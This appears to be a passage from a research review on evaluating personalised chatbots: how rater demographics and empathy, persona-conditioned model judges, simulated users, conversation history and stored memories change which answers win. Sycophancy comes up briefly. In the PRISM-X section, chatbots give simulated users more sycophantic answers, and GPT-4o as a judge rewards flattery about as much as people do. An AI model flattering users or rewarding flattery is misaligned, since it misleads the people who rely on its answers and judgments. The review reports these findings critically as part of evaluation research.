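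These are ratings of single answers, so a group that gives higher scores may still choose the same answer from a pair as other groups. A rater's group is also a poor guide to how that person will rate a particular answer, because people within each group disagreed widely. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within the political, ethnic and gender groups that Ali and colleagues compared.

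### Empathy and advice on personal dilemmas

Personality might predict preferences better than age or ethnicity. *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) tested this for empathy by reanalysing votes collected for *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024). Raters read dilemmas, such as whether someone short of money should lend some to a relative, and chose the better of two pieces of advice. Each of the 1,343 votes compared one of eight chatbots with a ninth, Qwen1.5-32B, and all nine are now obsolete.

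The raters also completed a questionnaire with separate scores for understanding other people's feelings (cognitive empathy) and sharing them (affective empathy). Wang and colleagues split the sample at the median and ranked the chatbots for each half. Llama-3-70b came in the top two among high-empathy raters but fifth overall. Qwen1.5-110B came first or second among low-empathy raters.

Length probably doesn't explain this contrast, because the two chatbots' answers averaged 224 and 233 words in Zhao and colleagues' full set. Raters called Llama's advice emotionally intelligent in 82% of cases and Qwen's in 58%. Llama used the fewest emotional words of the nine chatbots, but it often told people that their feelings were valid before giving advice. More empathetic people may value that reassurance.

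The samples are too small to support confident conclusions. Each chatbot had about 168 votes against the fixed opponent, or 84 in each half of the sample. The difference between two win rates, each based on 84 votes, has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and Wang and colleagues report ranks without margins of error. They found that people low in cognitive empathy put Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral in their top three, while people low in affective empathy put both near the bottom. They take this as a sign that the two kinds of empathy have distinct effects, but with samples this small, the pattern could easily arise by chance.

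The demographic results are weaker still. Qwen1.5-110B's rank differed by up to seven places between British and American raters, but there were only 26 Americans, who would have cast about 21 votes per chatbot if all raters voted equally often. Across all groups, the variance of its rank was 6.13, compared with an expected 6.67 if its rank among the nine chatbots were drawn at random for each group.

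In Wang and colleagues' study, American raters averaged 3.11 out of 5 for cognitive empathy and 3.18 for affective empathy, while British raters averaged 2.89 and 2.94. These figures contradict the paper's suggestion that British raters ranked Qwen lower because they were more empathetic. Women scored higher than men on both measures, but only by 0.13 and 0.21 points, so gender would be a poor substitute for measuring empathy directly. A stronger test would be to show raters the same advice with and without the reassuring sentences and check whether more empathetic people respond differently.

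## Simulated raters given a persona and a rewritten task

Small groups of real raters produce noisy rankings, as the 26 Americans in the study of empathy did. A language model can instead judge thousands of answers on behalf of any user an experimenter describes. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) did this for answers to programming problems. They gave each simulated rater a persona and also rewrote the problems as that user might have put them. The judgments changed far more than in any of the experiments with human raters, so it matters whether real programmers would differ as much.

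### How people test models for themselves

The researchers began by studying "vibe-testing", in which people try a model on their own tasks and judge the results by feel. They surveyed 51 volunteers from sites such as X and Reddit, only 6% of whom were non-technical. Among respondents, 82% had vibe-tested a model and 86% had used one that felt different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When asked how they judge answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their own way of working. People who volunteer for such a survey are probably unusually keen on testing models, so the 82% figure is weak evidence about ordinary users.

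Itzhak and colleagues drew on the survey and 40 public comparisons from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They concluded that people adapt both the tasks they try and the criteria they apply. Their experiment varied tasks and criteria together.

### Four invented programmers

The main experiment used 100 short Python problems from MBPP+, a benchmark with automatic tests for each solution. Models answered every problem in its original form, in versions rewritten for a persona, and in neutral rewrites that changed the wording without adding anything about the user.

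The four personas were a beginner student, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. Each had a description of one or two sentences and a weight from 1 to 5 for each of seven qualities, such as clarity and fit with the user's work. A simulated rater read the persona and two answers and picked a winner on each quality, and the weighted picks determined the overall winner. If only one answer passed the tests, it was supposed to win regardless. The raters were GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B, and they saw each pair in both orders.

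The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model also made by OpenAI. Ties, which count for neither model, made up at most 4% of comparisons in every row except the last, where they reached 12%.

| Prompt and judges | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| Neutral rewrite | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |
| Rewritten for the persona by GPT-5.1 | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |
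| The same, judged by Qwen3-14B alone | 72% | 53% | 20% | 40% |
| Rewritten for the persona by Qwen3-32B, without GPT-5.1 as a judge | 40% | 55% | 48% | 45% |

### Same answers, opposite verdicts

The original problems don't mention the user, so the persona could not have influenced the answers. The 88-point gap between the beginner and the advanced developer in the first row therefore comes from judging alone. Both models passed the tests on about 94% of these problems, so nearly all the verdicts were about presentation. GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to explain at length, like a tutor.

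The gap probably comes from the wording of the persona descriptions. The advanced developer's specifies "minimal guidance and concise outputs", while the researcher's specifies efficient code that is easy to modify and trace. A judge that has just read that the user likes brevity will probably choose the shorter answer, whatever the user's level of skill. Expertise doesn't explain the gap, because the researcher is also an expert and sided with the beginner. The weights don't explain it either. The researcher's and the advanced developer's weights differ by a single point on two of the seven qualities, and giving every quality equal weight left their results at 8% and 91%.

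A profile that Itzhak and colleagues derived from the YouTube channel Fireship supports this reading. The channel's maker is an advanced programmer but values simple, tutorial-style explanations for an audience. GPT-5.1 won only 28% of comparisons for this profile on 25 of the original problems, so changing one stated taste was enough to reverse an advanced user's preference.

### What rewriting the task changed

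The neutral rewrites changed the results by at most 3 points, so rewording alone had little effect. Rewriting for the persona raised GPT-5.1's share by 74 points for the beginner and lowered it by 33 points for the advanced developer. The beginner came to favour GPT-5.1 more than the advanced developer did.

This makes sense if both models can adapt when a prompt states what the user wants. GPT-5.1 explains more when a beginner asks for explanation, and GPT-OSS-20B explains less when a developer asks for brevity. The comparison then depends less on their default styles and more on how well each model follows the request. Across the four pairs of models and four personas, the rewrites increased the newer or larger model's share in 13 of 16 cases. For the beginner, for example, Gemini 3 Pro's share against the much smaller Gemma 3 4B rose from 48% on the original problems to 93% on the rewritten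 ones. Malaviya and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4o overtook Gemini 1.5 Flash only after both had received the user's requirements.

Adding only one to three words, such as "simple" for the beginner or "efficient" for the advanced developer, still moved GPT-5.1's share from 3% to 16% and from 91% to 84%, respectively, so greater length can't fully explain the larger shifts. But the full rewrites changed context, constraints and requested style together, so the experiment can't show which of these had the largest effect.

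The judges also read the rewritten prompt alongside the answers. It restated the persona's wishes, and part of the shift could come from that reminder. An experimenter could measure the reminder's effect by showing judges the adapted answers with the original problem, or by having the beginner's judge choose between answers written for the advanced developer.

### Correctness, contestants and a rewriter with an interest

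Rewriting may also have made some problems harder to solve. For the researcher persona, the share of comparisons in which both models passed the tests fell from about 94% to about 63%. Itzhak and colleagues inspected 20 prompts that had failed a check on whether the task was still the same, and found that all 20 preserved it. They also recalculated the win rates without the test results to see whether correctness was driving them. The recalculated figures match the originals in all 48 combinations of models, persona and prompt type, including the tie rates, which is very unlikely to happen by chance when so many tests failed. One set of figures may be a copy of the other, or the correctness rule may never have been applied. In either case, the recalculation doesn't show whether correctness drove the results.

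GPT-5.1 was one of the judges in its own evaluation and also wrote the personalised prompts. GPT-OSS-20B was another judge. With Qwen3-14B as the only judge, GPT-5.1's share of preferences on the rewritten problems fell from 58% to 40% for the advanced developer, reversing that persona's preference, and from 43% to 20% for the researcher. When Qwen3-32B wrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 did not judge, the beginner no longer preferred GPT-5.1. The paper describes the trends in these checks as broadly similar, which is fair for the direction of the shifts, but the winner after rewriting depends on which models wrote the prompts and judged the responses.

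Sampling error makes the closer results even less certain. The main analysis counts every judge's vote separately, although votes on the same problem are not independent. With only 100 problems and two rewrites of each, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is between 7 and 10 points. The 58% and 43% in the third row are therefore hard to distinguish from an even split, while the 3% and 91% in the first row are too far from 50% for sampling error to explain.

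### Agreement among judges and with graduate students

On average, two judges gave the same overall verdict on 78% of comparisons, with a Fleiss's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.39. Together, these figures imply that judges who picked each model as often as these did would have agreed about 64% of the time by chance. The judges clearly read the personas in similar ways, but less consistently than one would conclude from the 78% alone.

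Six graduate students then judged some of the same pairs while imagining they were the beginner or the advanced developer. On the original problems, they agreed with the models 89% of the time and with each other 94% of the time. The conditions favoured agreement because the researchers had removed long answers and pairs on which the model judges disagreed too much. The study also left out the pairing of GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B.

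On the rewritten problems, the students agreed with the models 50% of the time and with each other 40% of the time, while the models always agreed with each other. Itzhak and colleagues call this result inconclusive because the study included only eight such problems and the students said they had skimmed the longest answers. The most striking finding, the reversal after rewriting, therefore still lacks support from human raters.

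The check also had a more basic problem that a larger sample would not have fixed. When a graduate student reads that a beginner wants clear explanations and then picks the clearer one, this shows that the student understood the description, but it doesn't show that beginners prefer that answer. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) has the same problem. Its model judge matched the majority of computer science graduate students on 90% of 419 comparisons, but those students also based their choices on a supplied profile of someone else.

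### GPT-4o in place of 497 real people

*PRISM-X* compared simulated raters with the people they simulated. GPT-4o simulated 497 PRISM participants using their demographics, their descriptions of their own values and the instructions they had written for a chatbot. Each real participant had talked to four versions of a chatbot and ranked them. The simulated participants ranked the same versions, which gave 1,855 matched rankings.

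In one condition, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations before ranking the four versions. In the other, it held its own conversations with the versions. The first condition is easier but less useful in practice, because it requires the participant's real conversations.

| Measure | Read the real conversations | Held its own conversations | People compared with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
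| Correlation with people's overall scores for the four versions | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| Named the participant's favourite | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |
| Put a pair of versions in the participant's order | 61% | 56% | 79% |

Guessing would pick the favourite 25% of the time and order a pair correctly 50% of the time. The last column compares each person's ranking with the ratings they gave in the same session.

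The correlations are high but are based on only four points. GPT-4o also put the top two versions in the wrong order when it read the real conversations. For individuals, the 32.3% may be no better than always guessing the same version, since the version people picked most often after the opening replies was the favourite in 31.8% of cases.

### Right on average and wrong about individuals

Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer chatbot A and 40 prefer B. A simulator that picks A for 60 randomly chosen people and B for the other 40 gets A's win rate exactly right. But it correctly predicts the choices of only about 52 people (36 of the 60 who prefer A and 16 of the 40 who prefer B). A simulator that always picked A would be correct for 60 people, but it would put A's win rate at 100%.

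GPT-4o tended to favour the version it was shown first. When it held its own conversations, it ranked that version best in 44.9% of trials and the version shown last best in 7.2%. When it read the real conversations, the figures were 33.8% and 15.0%. People slightly favoured the version shown last, ranking it best in 28.6% of trials. Because the researchers shuffled the order for every trial, each version came first about equally often, so GPT-4o's error largely cancelled out of the overall ranking, though not for individuals whose favourite was shown last.

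GPT-4o also shared many of people's general preferences. Both favored longer and more specific answers, and both rewarded sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) to about the same degree. A simulator with these preferences can pick the version most people like without any information about how individuals differ.

*What Would GPT Click* (2026) found a related problem in usability tests that record where people first click on a design. In 96% of tasks, simulating participants one at a time matched the real clicks less closely than simulating the whole population in a single prompt. More detailed role-play does not necessarily capture more of the variety among people.

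### Simulated users write unusual prompts

GPT-4o's drop in accuracy when it held its own conversations matters for any experiment that uses model-written prompts. In *PRISM-X*, simulated users favoured general policy topics like universal basic income and remote work, while topics like abortion and immigration came up mainly among real people. Simulated users also resembled one another much more than real people did, especially when they discussed emotional wellbeing.

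A model also scored how natural and informal the users' writing was on a 10-point scale, and real users averaged 7.3 while simulated users averaged 2.3. Simulated users often repeated details from their profiles word for word. The chatbots gave simulated users more opinionated, specific and sycophantic answers than they gave people, so the simulated raters were judging different answers from the ones people judged.

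*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports a similar difference in customer service. One simulator gave 4.8 details per message, such as account or order numbers, while real customers gave 2.6. The extra details made the task easier for the system being tested. The personalised coding prompts may have the same flaw. A real beginner may not know to ask for a step-by-step explanation, and might instead type a vague request and prefer whichever model guessed what was missing.

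### Comparing persona judges with the people described

Several studies from 2026 compare simulated raters with real people from the group the persona describes, mostly on simpler tasks than choosing between chatbot answers. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) gave 23 open models the gender, age, ethnicity or education of people who had rated how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. They compared each model's spread of ratings with the real group's.

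On a five-point scale, Black raters found texts 0.21 points more offensive than the average rater did. Telling chat-trained models that the rater was Black raised their ratings by 0.32 points. Women's ratings differed from the average by only 0.01 points, but telling the models that the rater was a woman raised their ratings by 0.16. Asian raters found emails slightly less polite than average, but the models rated emails as more polite when given an Asian persona.

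A model that starts far from the average could need a shift of a different size to match a group, so these comparisons aren't decisive on their own. But the direct comparison supports the same conclusion. On offensiveness, the chat-trained models were further from Black, Asian and female raters with a persona than without one. The persona brought versions of the models without chat training closer to every ethnic and gender group, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that chat training causes the problem.

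More detailed profiles do not reliably help. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested every combination of the available attributes on five rating tasks with five small open models. They report that agreement with people peaks at one to three attributes and falls with the full profile. This comparison is uneven, because eight attributes form 56 sets of three but only one full set, and the best of 56 sets will score well partly by luck. The politeness results don't have this weakness. Trying 31 combinations gave profiles an advantage over no profile, yet for four of the five models no combination did better.

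He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, used models to predict how 32 trained annotators chose between two chatbot replies, with "neutral" as a third option, rather than how they rated single texts. They gave the models up to eight of each annotator's past choices instead of a description of the annotator, and in some conditions included the annotator's spoken reasons.

Without any information about the annotator, the models predicted 45% of choices about harmlessness and 50% about helpfulness. The best consistent set-up, with eight examples and reasons, reached 58% and 56%. Predictions were 3 to 4 points more accurate with the annotator's own examples than with someone else's, so the models did use some information specific to the annotator. But the method was not significantly more accurate than always guessing the annotator's most common answer. Because He and colleagues did not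 ask annotators to repeat their choices, the highest achievable accuracy is unknown.

He and colleagues also tested the cases in which an annotator disagreed with the majority, so predicting the majority's choice would always be wrong. The models were right 36% to 37% of the time. The researchers treat this as evidence that the models can predict individual choices, but choosing randomly among three options would be right 33% of the time.

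### One beginner or many

The 3% for the beginner comes from one invented person's verdicts on 100 problems, so it is not the share of beginners who prefer GPT-5.1. If 70% of real beginners had that persona's tastes and 30% had the advanced developer's, GPT-5.1 would win about 29% of their votes on the original problems. Generating more verdicts from the same persona would make the 3% more precise, but finding out how many real beginners share its tastes requires data from beginners.

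Persona experiments are better at showing that a verdict depends on a particular criterion. The coding experiment gives good evidence that a preference for brevity can reverse the choice between two correct solutions. A developer could use such a result to decide which qualities to ask real users about. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) recommends using personas in a similar way when judging search results. Personas did not consistently bring models' relevance judgements closer to people's, but they helped reveal which judgements depend on the assessor's perspective.

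*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses model ratings as a rough first estimate of a group's average rating, then corrects it with ratings from members of the group. This method requires recruiting people, which research on personalised chatbots rarely does. Of the 31 papers on personalisation that Balepur and colleagues found at a leading language-technology conference in 2025, 17 used model judges and only two ran studies with real end users.

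## Earlier turns and stored memories

The personas in those coding experiments were short descriptions written in advance. In ordinary use, a chatbot learns about people from what they typed earlier in the conversation or in previous ones. Suppose someone asks for a travel laptop, gives a budget, says it must run Linux, rejects one suggestion and then writes "Which is better?" Without the earlier turns, a chatbot can't answer that question, and a rater can't choose between two answers to it.

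### What the last message leaves out

Evaluations often treat a user's last message as the whole question. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, 2026) measured what this loses, using 180 English conversations, half from PRISM and half from a private commercial collection. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini answered each last message three times, once with all the earlier turns, once with none, and once with a summary of at most 160 words. Another OpenAI model, gpt-5.5, read the full conversation and compared the answers. It was instructed to ignore wording, tone and detail, and to report a material difference only if the user might act differently as a result, for example by buying a different laptop.

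Answers to the last message alone differed materially from answers to the whole conversation in 44.7% of cases (95% interval 33.8% to 56.1%). They also scored lower for satisfying the request, averaging 3.31 out of 4 compared with 3.80. Answers to the whole conversation scored higher in 36.2% of cases and lower in 6.0%. Adding the summary raised the average to 3.78, but 30.8% of those answers still differed materially from answers to the whole conversation.

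Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because a model can give different answers to identical input. Tannenbaum generated only one answer per condition, so we don't know how often two answers to the same full conversation would differ. But replacing the earlier turns with a summary should only add to the differences that occur by chance, so chance can explain at most roughly 31 of the 45 points. The missing turns would then account for at least 14 points, with an interval of 5 to 24.

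The rate of material differences also depends on the kind of conversation. It was 68.5% in the commercial collection and 35.4% in PRISM, which received 72% of the weight in the overall figure. The sample left out high-stakes medical, legal and financial requests, where an earlier detail might matter most.

The experiment measures how an answer changes when the chatbot can't see the earlier conversation. No person judged the answers, so it doesn't show whether that history changes which answers people prefer. It does reveal a problem for studies that replay only the last message of a conversation, because their raters see different answers from the ones users would have received. Showing raters the conversation afterwards wouldn't fix this, since the answers would still have been generated without it.

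### Raters who see less of the conversation

*Context Does Matter* (2024) tested how earlier turns affect raters by keeping the responses fixed and varying how much of the preceding dialogue annotators read. In each dialogue, a system helped someone with a task, such as finding a film, and annotators labelled how relevant and useful a response was. Annotators who saw no earlier dialogue were more inclined to call the response relevant. They had no evidence that it wasn't, and they relied on assumptions about what the user had asked before.

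Hiding the history could therefore make two answers look more alike than they are. A rater who never saw the laptop buyer's budget can't penalise the answer that ignores it, and may choose on style instead. But the annotators labelled one response at a time, so the study doesn't show how often history would change which of two answers people prefer.

### Bold text in short and longer conversations

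People who keep chatting before they vote have more information about both models. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, compared votes cast after one question with votes cast after several on Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Arena. They analysed 137,113 votes with a clear winner, of which 11.3% came after more than one question. They considered only the text on screen when each vote was cast, since 11.2% of the conversations continued afterwards.

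In single-turn votes, having one standard deviation more bold text than the rival answer was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning, compared with 7.4% in multi-turn votes. If the two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one with more bold text would win about 57% of single-turn votes and 52% of multi-turn votes.

Longer answers also tend to contain more bold text, so part of this association may be due to length. The next table comes from a model that includes formatting, length and language together. Each figure is the change in the odds of winning per standard deviation.

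| Feature | One question | Several questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +15.8% | +3.1% |
| Headings | +8.6% | +3.5% |
| Length | +10.9% | +7.7% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.2% | +13.7% |

The falls for bold text and headings were statistically significant, while those for length and vocabulary were not. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text and headings help voters find the main points, and matter less once voters have seen how each model follows instructions and handles corrections. They present this as a hypothesis because users decide whether to continue. Someone may ask a second question because the first two answers were equally good, or because formatting matters little for the task. The fall remained when the researchers let the effect of formatting vary by topic, but the data don't identify users, so people who hold long conversations may just care less about bold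 text than people who vote straight away.

The way the researchers counted bold text may also exaggerate the fall. They added up the bold phrases in all the answers on screen, so a lead of 12 phrases after one question is 12 in a single answer, but after four questions it averages three per answer and is less noticeable. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because length is also a running total and its association fell much less. Vocabulary variety, however, is an average within short stretches of text, so its stability is not a fair comparison.

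An experiment could settle the question by randomly adding or removing bold text in otherwise identical answers and asking for votes at different points in a conversation.

### Asking for a comparison in the middle of a conversation

On Compar:IA, each model continues from its own earlier answers, so after the first turn the two models are responding to different conversations. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a method that gives both models the same conversation, including the user's last message. Users of the company's chat application talk to one model, and the application occasionally invites them to compare that model's next answer with one from a hidden challenger.

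Users can skip a comparison only before they see the answers, so what the answers contain can't affect whether they skip. Those who don't skip choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad", without knowing which model wrote which. The winning answer stays in the conversation, or if there is a tie, the current model's answer stays. The application then suggests switching to the winning model, but users can keep their current one. One conversation can include several comparisons and model changes.

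This design collects votes when people are in the middle of a real task, but it also gives the two models different roles. The current model usually wrote some of the earlier answers, and the challenger has to continue from text it didn't write. Scale AI therefore adds a term for the current model to the Bradley–Terry formula. If A is the current model, the chance that it wins is in effect:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B + c))

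If users chose the current model in 55% of comparisons between equally good models, c would be about 0.2. The report doesn't give the estimated value of c.

Even a published value of c would be hard to interpret as an effect of history, because one value for everyone combines two influences. Users might prefer an answer that continues in a familiar style, which would be an effect of history. But they also chose their current model, or stayed with it after a comparison, so it probably suits their personal taste better than a random challenger does. About 60% of participants made three or fewer comparisons, too few to estimate most people's individual tastes. Scale AI could isolate the effect of history by showing the same pairs of answers to other raters, with and without the earlier turns.

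### Answers written with the user's own memories

The 87 participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to generate a profile of themselves and a list of their recent queries. They could edit the profile, and they added events from the past month. For each query, software retrieved the nine most similar memories. One of three models, chosen at random, then wrote two answers, one with those memories and one without.

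The researchers also varied the model's instructions for using memories. The conservative instruction was to use a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer. The ordinary one was to use memories where relevant, and the aggressive one was to look for connections to the user's life even in factual questions. The table shows which answer participants preferred.

| Instructions or model | Without memories | With memories | About the same |
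|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 40.6% | 43.3% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary | 41.9% | 38.7% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive | 49.3% | 34.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2, ordinary | 34.9% | 44.1% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary | 59.5% | 30.7% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, ordinary | 36.5% | 48.1% | 15.4% |

The paper doesn't say how many of its 821 usable judgements fall under each set of instructions. If they were evenly divided, each lead in the first three rows would have a margin of error of about 11 points. The 3-point gaps under conservative and ordinary instructions are therefore compatible with no preference, but the 15-point gap under aggressive instructions is probably real. The lead changed by 17 points between conservative and aggressive instructions, just above the 15-point margin of error for that change. The true margins are somewhat wider because each participant made about nine judgements.

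The results for individual models can't come from exactly the same comparisons as the overall result for ordinary instructions, because no mixture of the three models' figures gives 38.7% preferring answers with memories and 19.4% ties. But the models also differ in the 291 comparisons where participants called one answer much better. The published shares imply that, in these comparisons, people preferred Gemini's answer without memories in 96 of 136 cases and Claude's answer with memories in 34 of 45. Whether people like personalised answers apparently depends a great deal on which model writes them.

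Two examples suggest why. One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. The stored memories included a Spider-Man trilogy, so the chatbot could use them to recommend one film a night. Without memories, it had to ask what "them" meant. The participant slightly preferred the answer with memories. Here the memories replaced information that had probably come up earlier in the original conversation. Another participant had a presentation due the next day and asked when to work on it. With memories, the chatbot scheduled the first session for noon, the person's most productive time. But the participant judged the answer without memories, which had a fuller plan with a break and a rehearsal, much better.

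Neither participant gave a reason, but the plan's completeness may have mattered more than its lack of personal detail. Across the 291 clear preferences, the best predictors of a win for the answer with memories were having more headings than the other answer and being longer, followed by the relevance of the memories. People who vote against an answer with memories are therefore not always objecting to personalisation.

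### How the researchers chose the comparisons

A model ranked the candidate pairs from each participant's own queries, and participants judged only the 15 in which memories had made the largest difference. This avoids wasting their time on near-identical answers, but the resulting percentages don't describe everyday use. If people couldn't tell apart the answers to the other 85 of 100 queries, memories would help in about 6% of all queries and harm in another 6% under ordinary instructions. The selection may have been less severe, because the prompt in the appendix specifies 30 queries instead of 100.

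The ranking may also have favoured answers that mentioned personal details too often, since those differ most from ordinary answers. Participants also knew from their instructions that the answers differed in how they used memory. A user who didn't know this might not notice a small personal detail, or might like it without wondering where it came from.

Judging single replies could also miss benefits that develop over time. In the field study *MEM-STRESS* (2026), some users had a stress-management chatbot that remembered data from their wearable devices. They noticed the memory and found the chatbot more personal, but its usability scores did not differ significantly from those of the version without this memory. The memory was linked more to feeling understood than to higher ratings of the chatbot's advice.

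### Automatic judges and the appeal of memory

Automatic judges chose the answer with memories much more often than the participants did. On the 291 clear preferences, participants chose it 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, acting as a simulated rater with access to the memories, chose it 67.2% of the time. Skywork, a publicly available reward model, chose it 81.1% of the time.

Neither judge predicted individual choices well. GPT-5.2 matched the participant in about 58% of cases and Skywork in 53%, while always choosing the answer without memories would have been right in 55%. When the researchers removed the memories from Skywork's input, it chose the answer with memories only 19.6% of the time, perhaps because personal references then looked like irrelevant or invented details. A judge that has the memories apparently favours answers whose personal references match the profile, whether or not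 those references help. A developer who used such a judge to improve a memory system would probably end up with more personalisation than these participants wanted.

### A preference that applies at one dinner and not another

Even an accurate memory of a lasting preference can be the wrong basis for an answer. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of someone who thinks food that is "less than mouth-numbing" isn't worth ordering. At a noodle place, this person asks a chatbot, "What should I order?"

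The better answer to the same request from the same user can depend on who else is eating. Suppose a user who likes very spicy food asks what to have for dinner. If they are choosing only for themselves, a good answer uses the preference and suggests Sichuan hot pot at the highest heat. If they are sharing the dish with someone who got hiccups from the table sauce, a mild beef noodle soup with chilli oil on the side makes more sense.

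A rater who knew only the user's taste would choose the hot pot both times. The user would presumably choose differently on the two evenings, and an analyst who saw only the request and the votes might attribute the difference to carelessness.

Lu and colleagues built 1,227 such pairs of situations from 45 preferences and tested eight models. When the models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0% of pairs, and wrote suitable answers to both in only 3.6% to 18.3%. They did better when choosing from four prepared replies, and the best model succeeded in 66.4% of pairs.

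Models wrote the situations, and another model scored the written answers. The researchers revised more than half of the 200 pairs before two annotators checked them. Both annotators agreed with the intended contrast in 180 pairs, but in 16 they thought the preference applied in the opposite situation. Some of the scoring is also debatable. In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee had enough credit only for coffee from a cheap self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 lost a point for advising them to skip it and walk to another shop, though a person with that preference might well have agreed.

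*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) found a similar gap between choosing and writing in formal writing tasks. When Gemma-4-31B-it, an open Google model, only had to say whether each stored preference applied, it correctly rejected 99% of those that didn't. When it had to write the text, those unsuitable preferences showed strongly in the writing, with an average score of 9.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. Asking the model to decide first and then write reduced the score to 1.83, but it also increased the share of applicable preferences that the model wrongly rejected from 12% to 36%.

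These results help explain why people rejected so many answers with memories. The models can often identify an irrelevant memory, but they tend to use whatever memories they have when writing an answer.

### Choosing again after three days

A change of situation may also explain some of the inconsistency in the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people kept their earlier choice in only 68% of comparisons. Someone who needed a schedule for the next day's presentation won't need it three days later, and might reasonably judge the answers by a different standard. The test can't distinguish such changes from mood, inattention or a lack of preference.

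Participants were more consistent about strong preferences than slight ones, but the 15-point difference is within its margin of error of about 22 points. The researchers still used it as a reason to test their prediction methods only on strong preferences.

The overall rate matters for any study that counts how many people change their minds. Suppose an experimenter asks people to choose between two answers, tells them more about the user three days later, and finds that 40% switch. If the repeat test is a fair guide, about 32% would have switched without the new information, so only 8 points could be attributed to it. The repeat test also has to cover the same interval as the experiment. In *PRISM-X*, participants put pairs of chatbots in a consistent order 79% of the time within a single session, so fewer people would switch by chance in a half-hour experiment.

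Win rates behave differently, because random switches in opposite directions tend to cancel out. Inconsistency pulls a win rate towards 50% and makes real changes look smaller. Suppose two thirds of people lean towards answer A, and everyone follows their leaning 80% of the time, which would produce the 68% repeat agreement. A will win 60% of the votes. If new information reduces the share leaning towards A to one half, a drop of 17 points, A's win rate will fall by only 10 points, to 50%.

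Inconsistency therefore can't explain a shift in win rate that is larger than its sampling error. For the same reason, a small shift, or none, is weak evidence that context doesn't matter, especially in a study with a few hundred votes.

Inconsistency also makes people look more different than they are. Two people with the same leanings, who each follow them 80% of the time, will agree in only 68% of comparisons. In the experiment by Malaviya and colleagues, two raters gave the same verdict about 45% of the time without context and 50% when they knew who was asking. The gap between these figures and 68% suggests that people also disagree for more lasting reasons. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the two tests used different answers and the repeat test left out comparisons that participants had first called a tie.

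*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained a reward model on participants' choices that predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences of people it had not seen before. The paper describes this as approaching the 73.9% repeat agreement for such preferences, but the best possible accuracy is about 85%, which someone could reach by knowing all these people's leanings. Guessing the more popular version for each of the three models would be right about 64% of the time, so the reward model is a real improvement on guessing but still well short of the limit.

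## Whether people prefer a model tuned to their own ratings

The memory experiments gave a chatbot facts about the user without specifying how to use them. A developer can instead train a model on the user's own ratings, so that it learns the user's preferences without anyone describing them. The human half of *PRISM-X* tested whether people prefer a model adapted in this way. In September 2025, 530 people who had rated chatbot answers for PRISM in 2023 returned to compare four models without being told which was which. One of the four was adapted to their 2023 ratings.

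### Four models, four conversations

The returning participants came from 52 countries, although 42% were born in Britain or the United States. All four models were versions of Llama:

- a generic model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), as Meta released it
- a prompted model, which received a description of the user in its instructions
- a pooled model, which the researchers fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings
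- an individual model, which they fine-tuned on the same ratings but with a separate learned code for each person

Each participant was randomly assigned one of four versions of the prompted model. The model had either 8 or 70 billion parameters, and its description of the participant contained either demographic facts alone or those facts plus the participant's 2023 statement of how a chatbot should behave and a summary of their past choices.

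Each participant had four sessions, one per topic. Three topics were PRISM's unguided, values-guided and controversy-guided conversations, and the fourth, emotional wellbeing, was new. Participants typed one opening message, saw the four models' answers side by side and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100 and bid for a weekly subscription to each.

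All four models answered the same opening message from the same person, so differences in topic or in how generously people rate could not have given one model an advantage.

### How a model learns a code for each person

The individual model uses a method from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). Ordinary preference fine-tuning makes the answers people chose more probable, regardless of who chose them.

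The new method gives each person a code, which the software places before their prompt. The code is made of numbers rather than words and takes up the space of ten tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Each code is a blend of ten shared components. Training fits the components to everyone's ratings and sets only the ten proportions of the blend separately for each person. People with similar tastes can therefore end up with similar codes and benefit from one another's ratings.

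Training adjusts each rater's code together with the model. For each rated pair, training gives equal weight to the rater's own code and a generic code, which the model can use for people who don't have their own. During the experiment, the model used the code that matched the participant's PRISM identity number.

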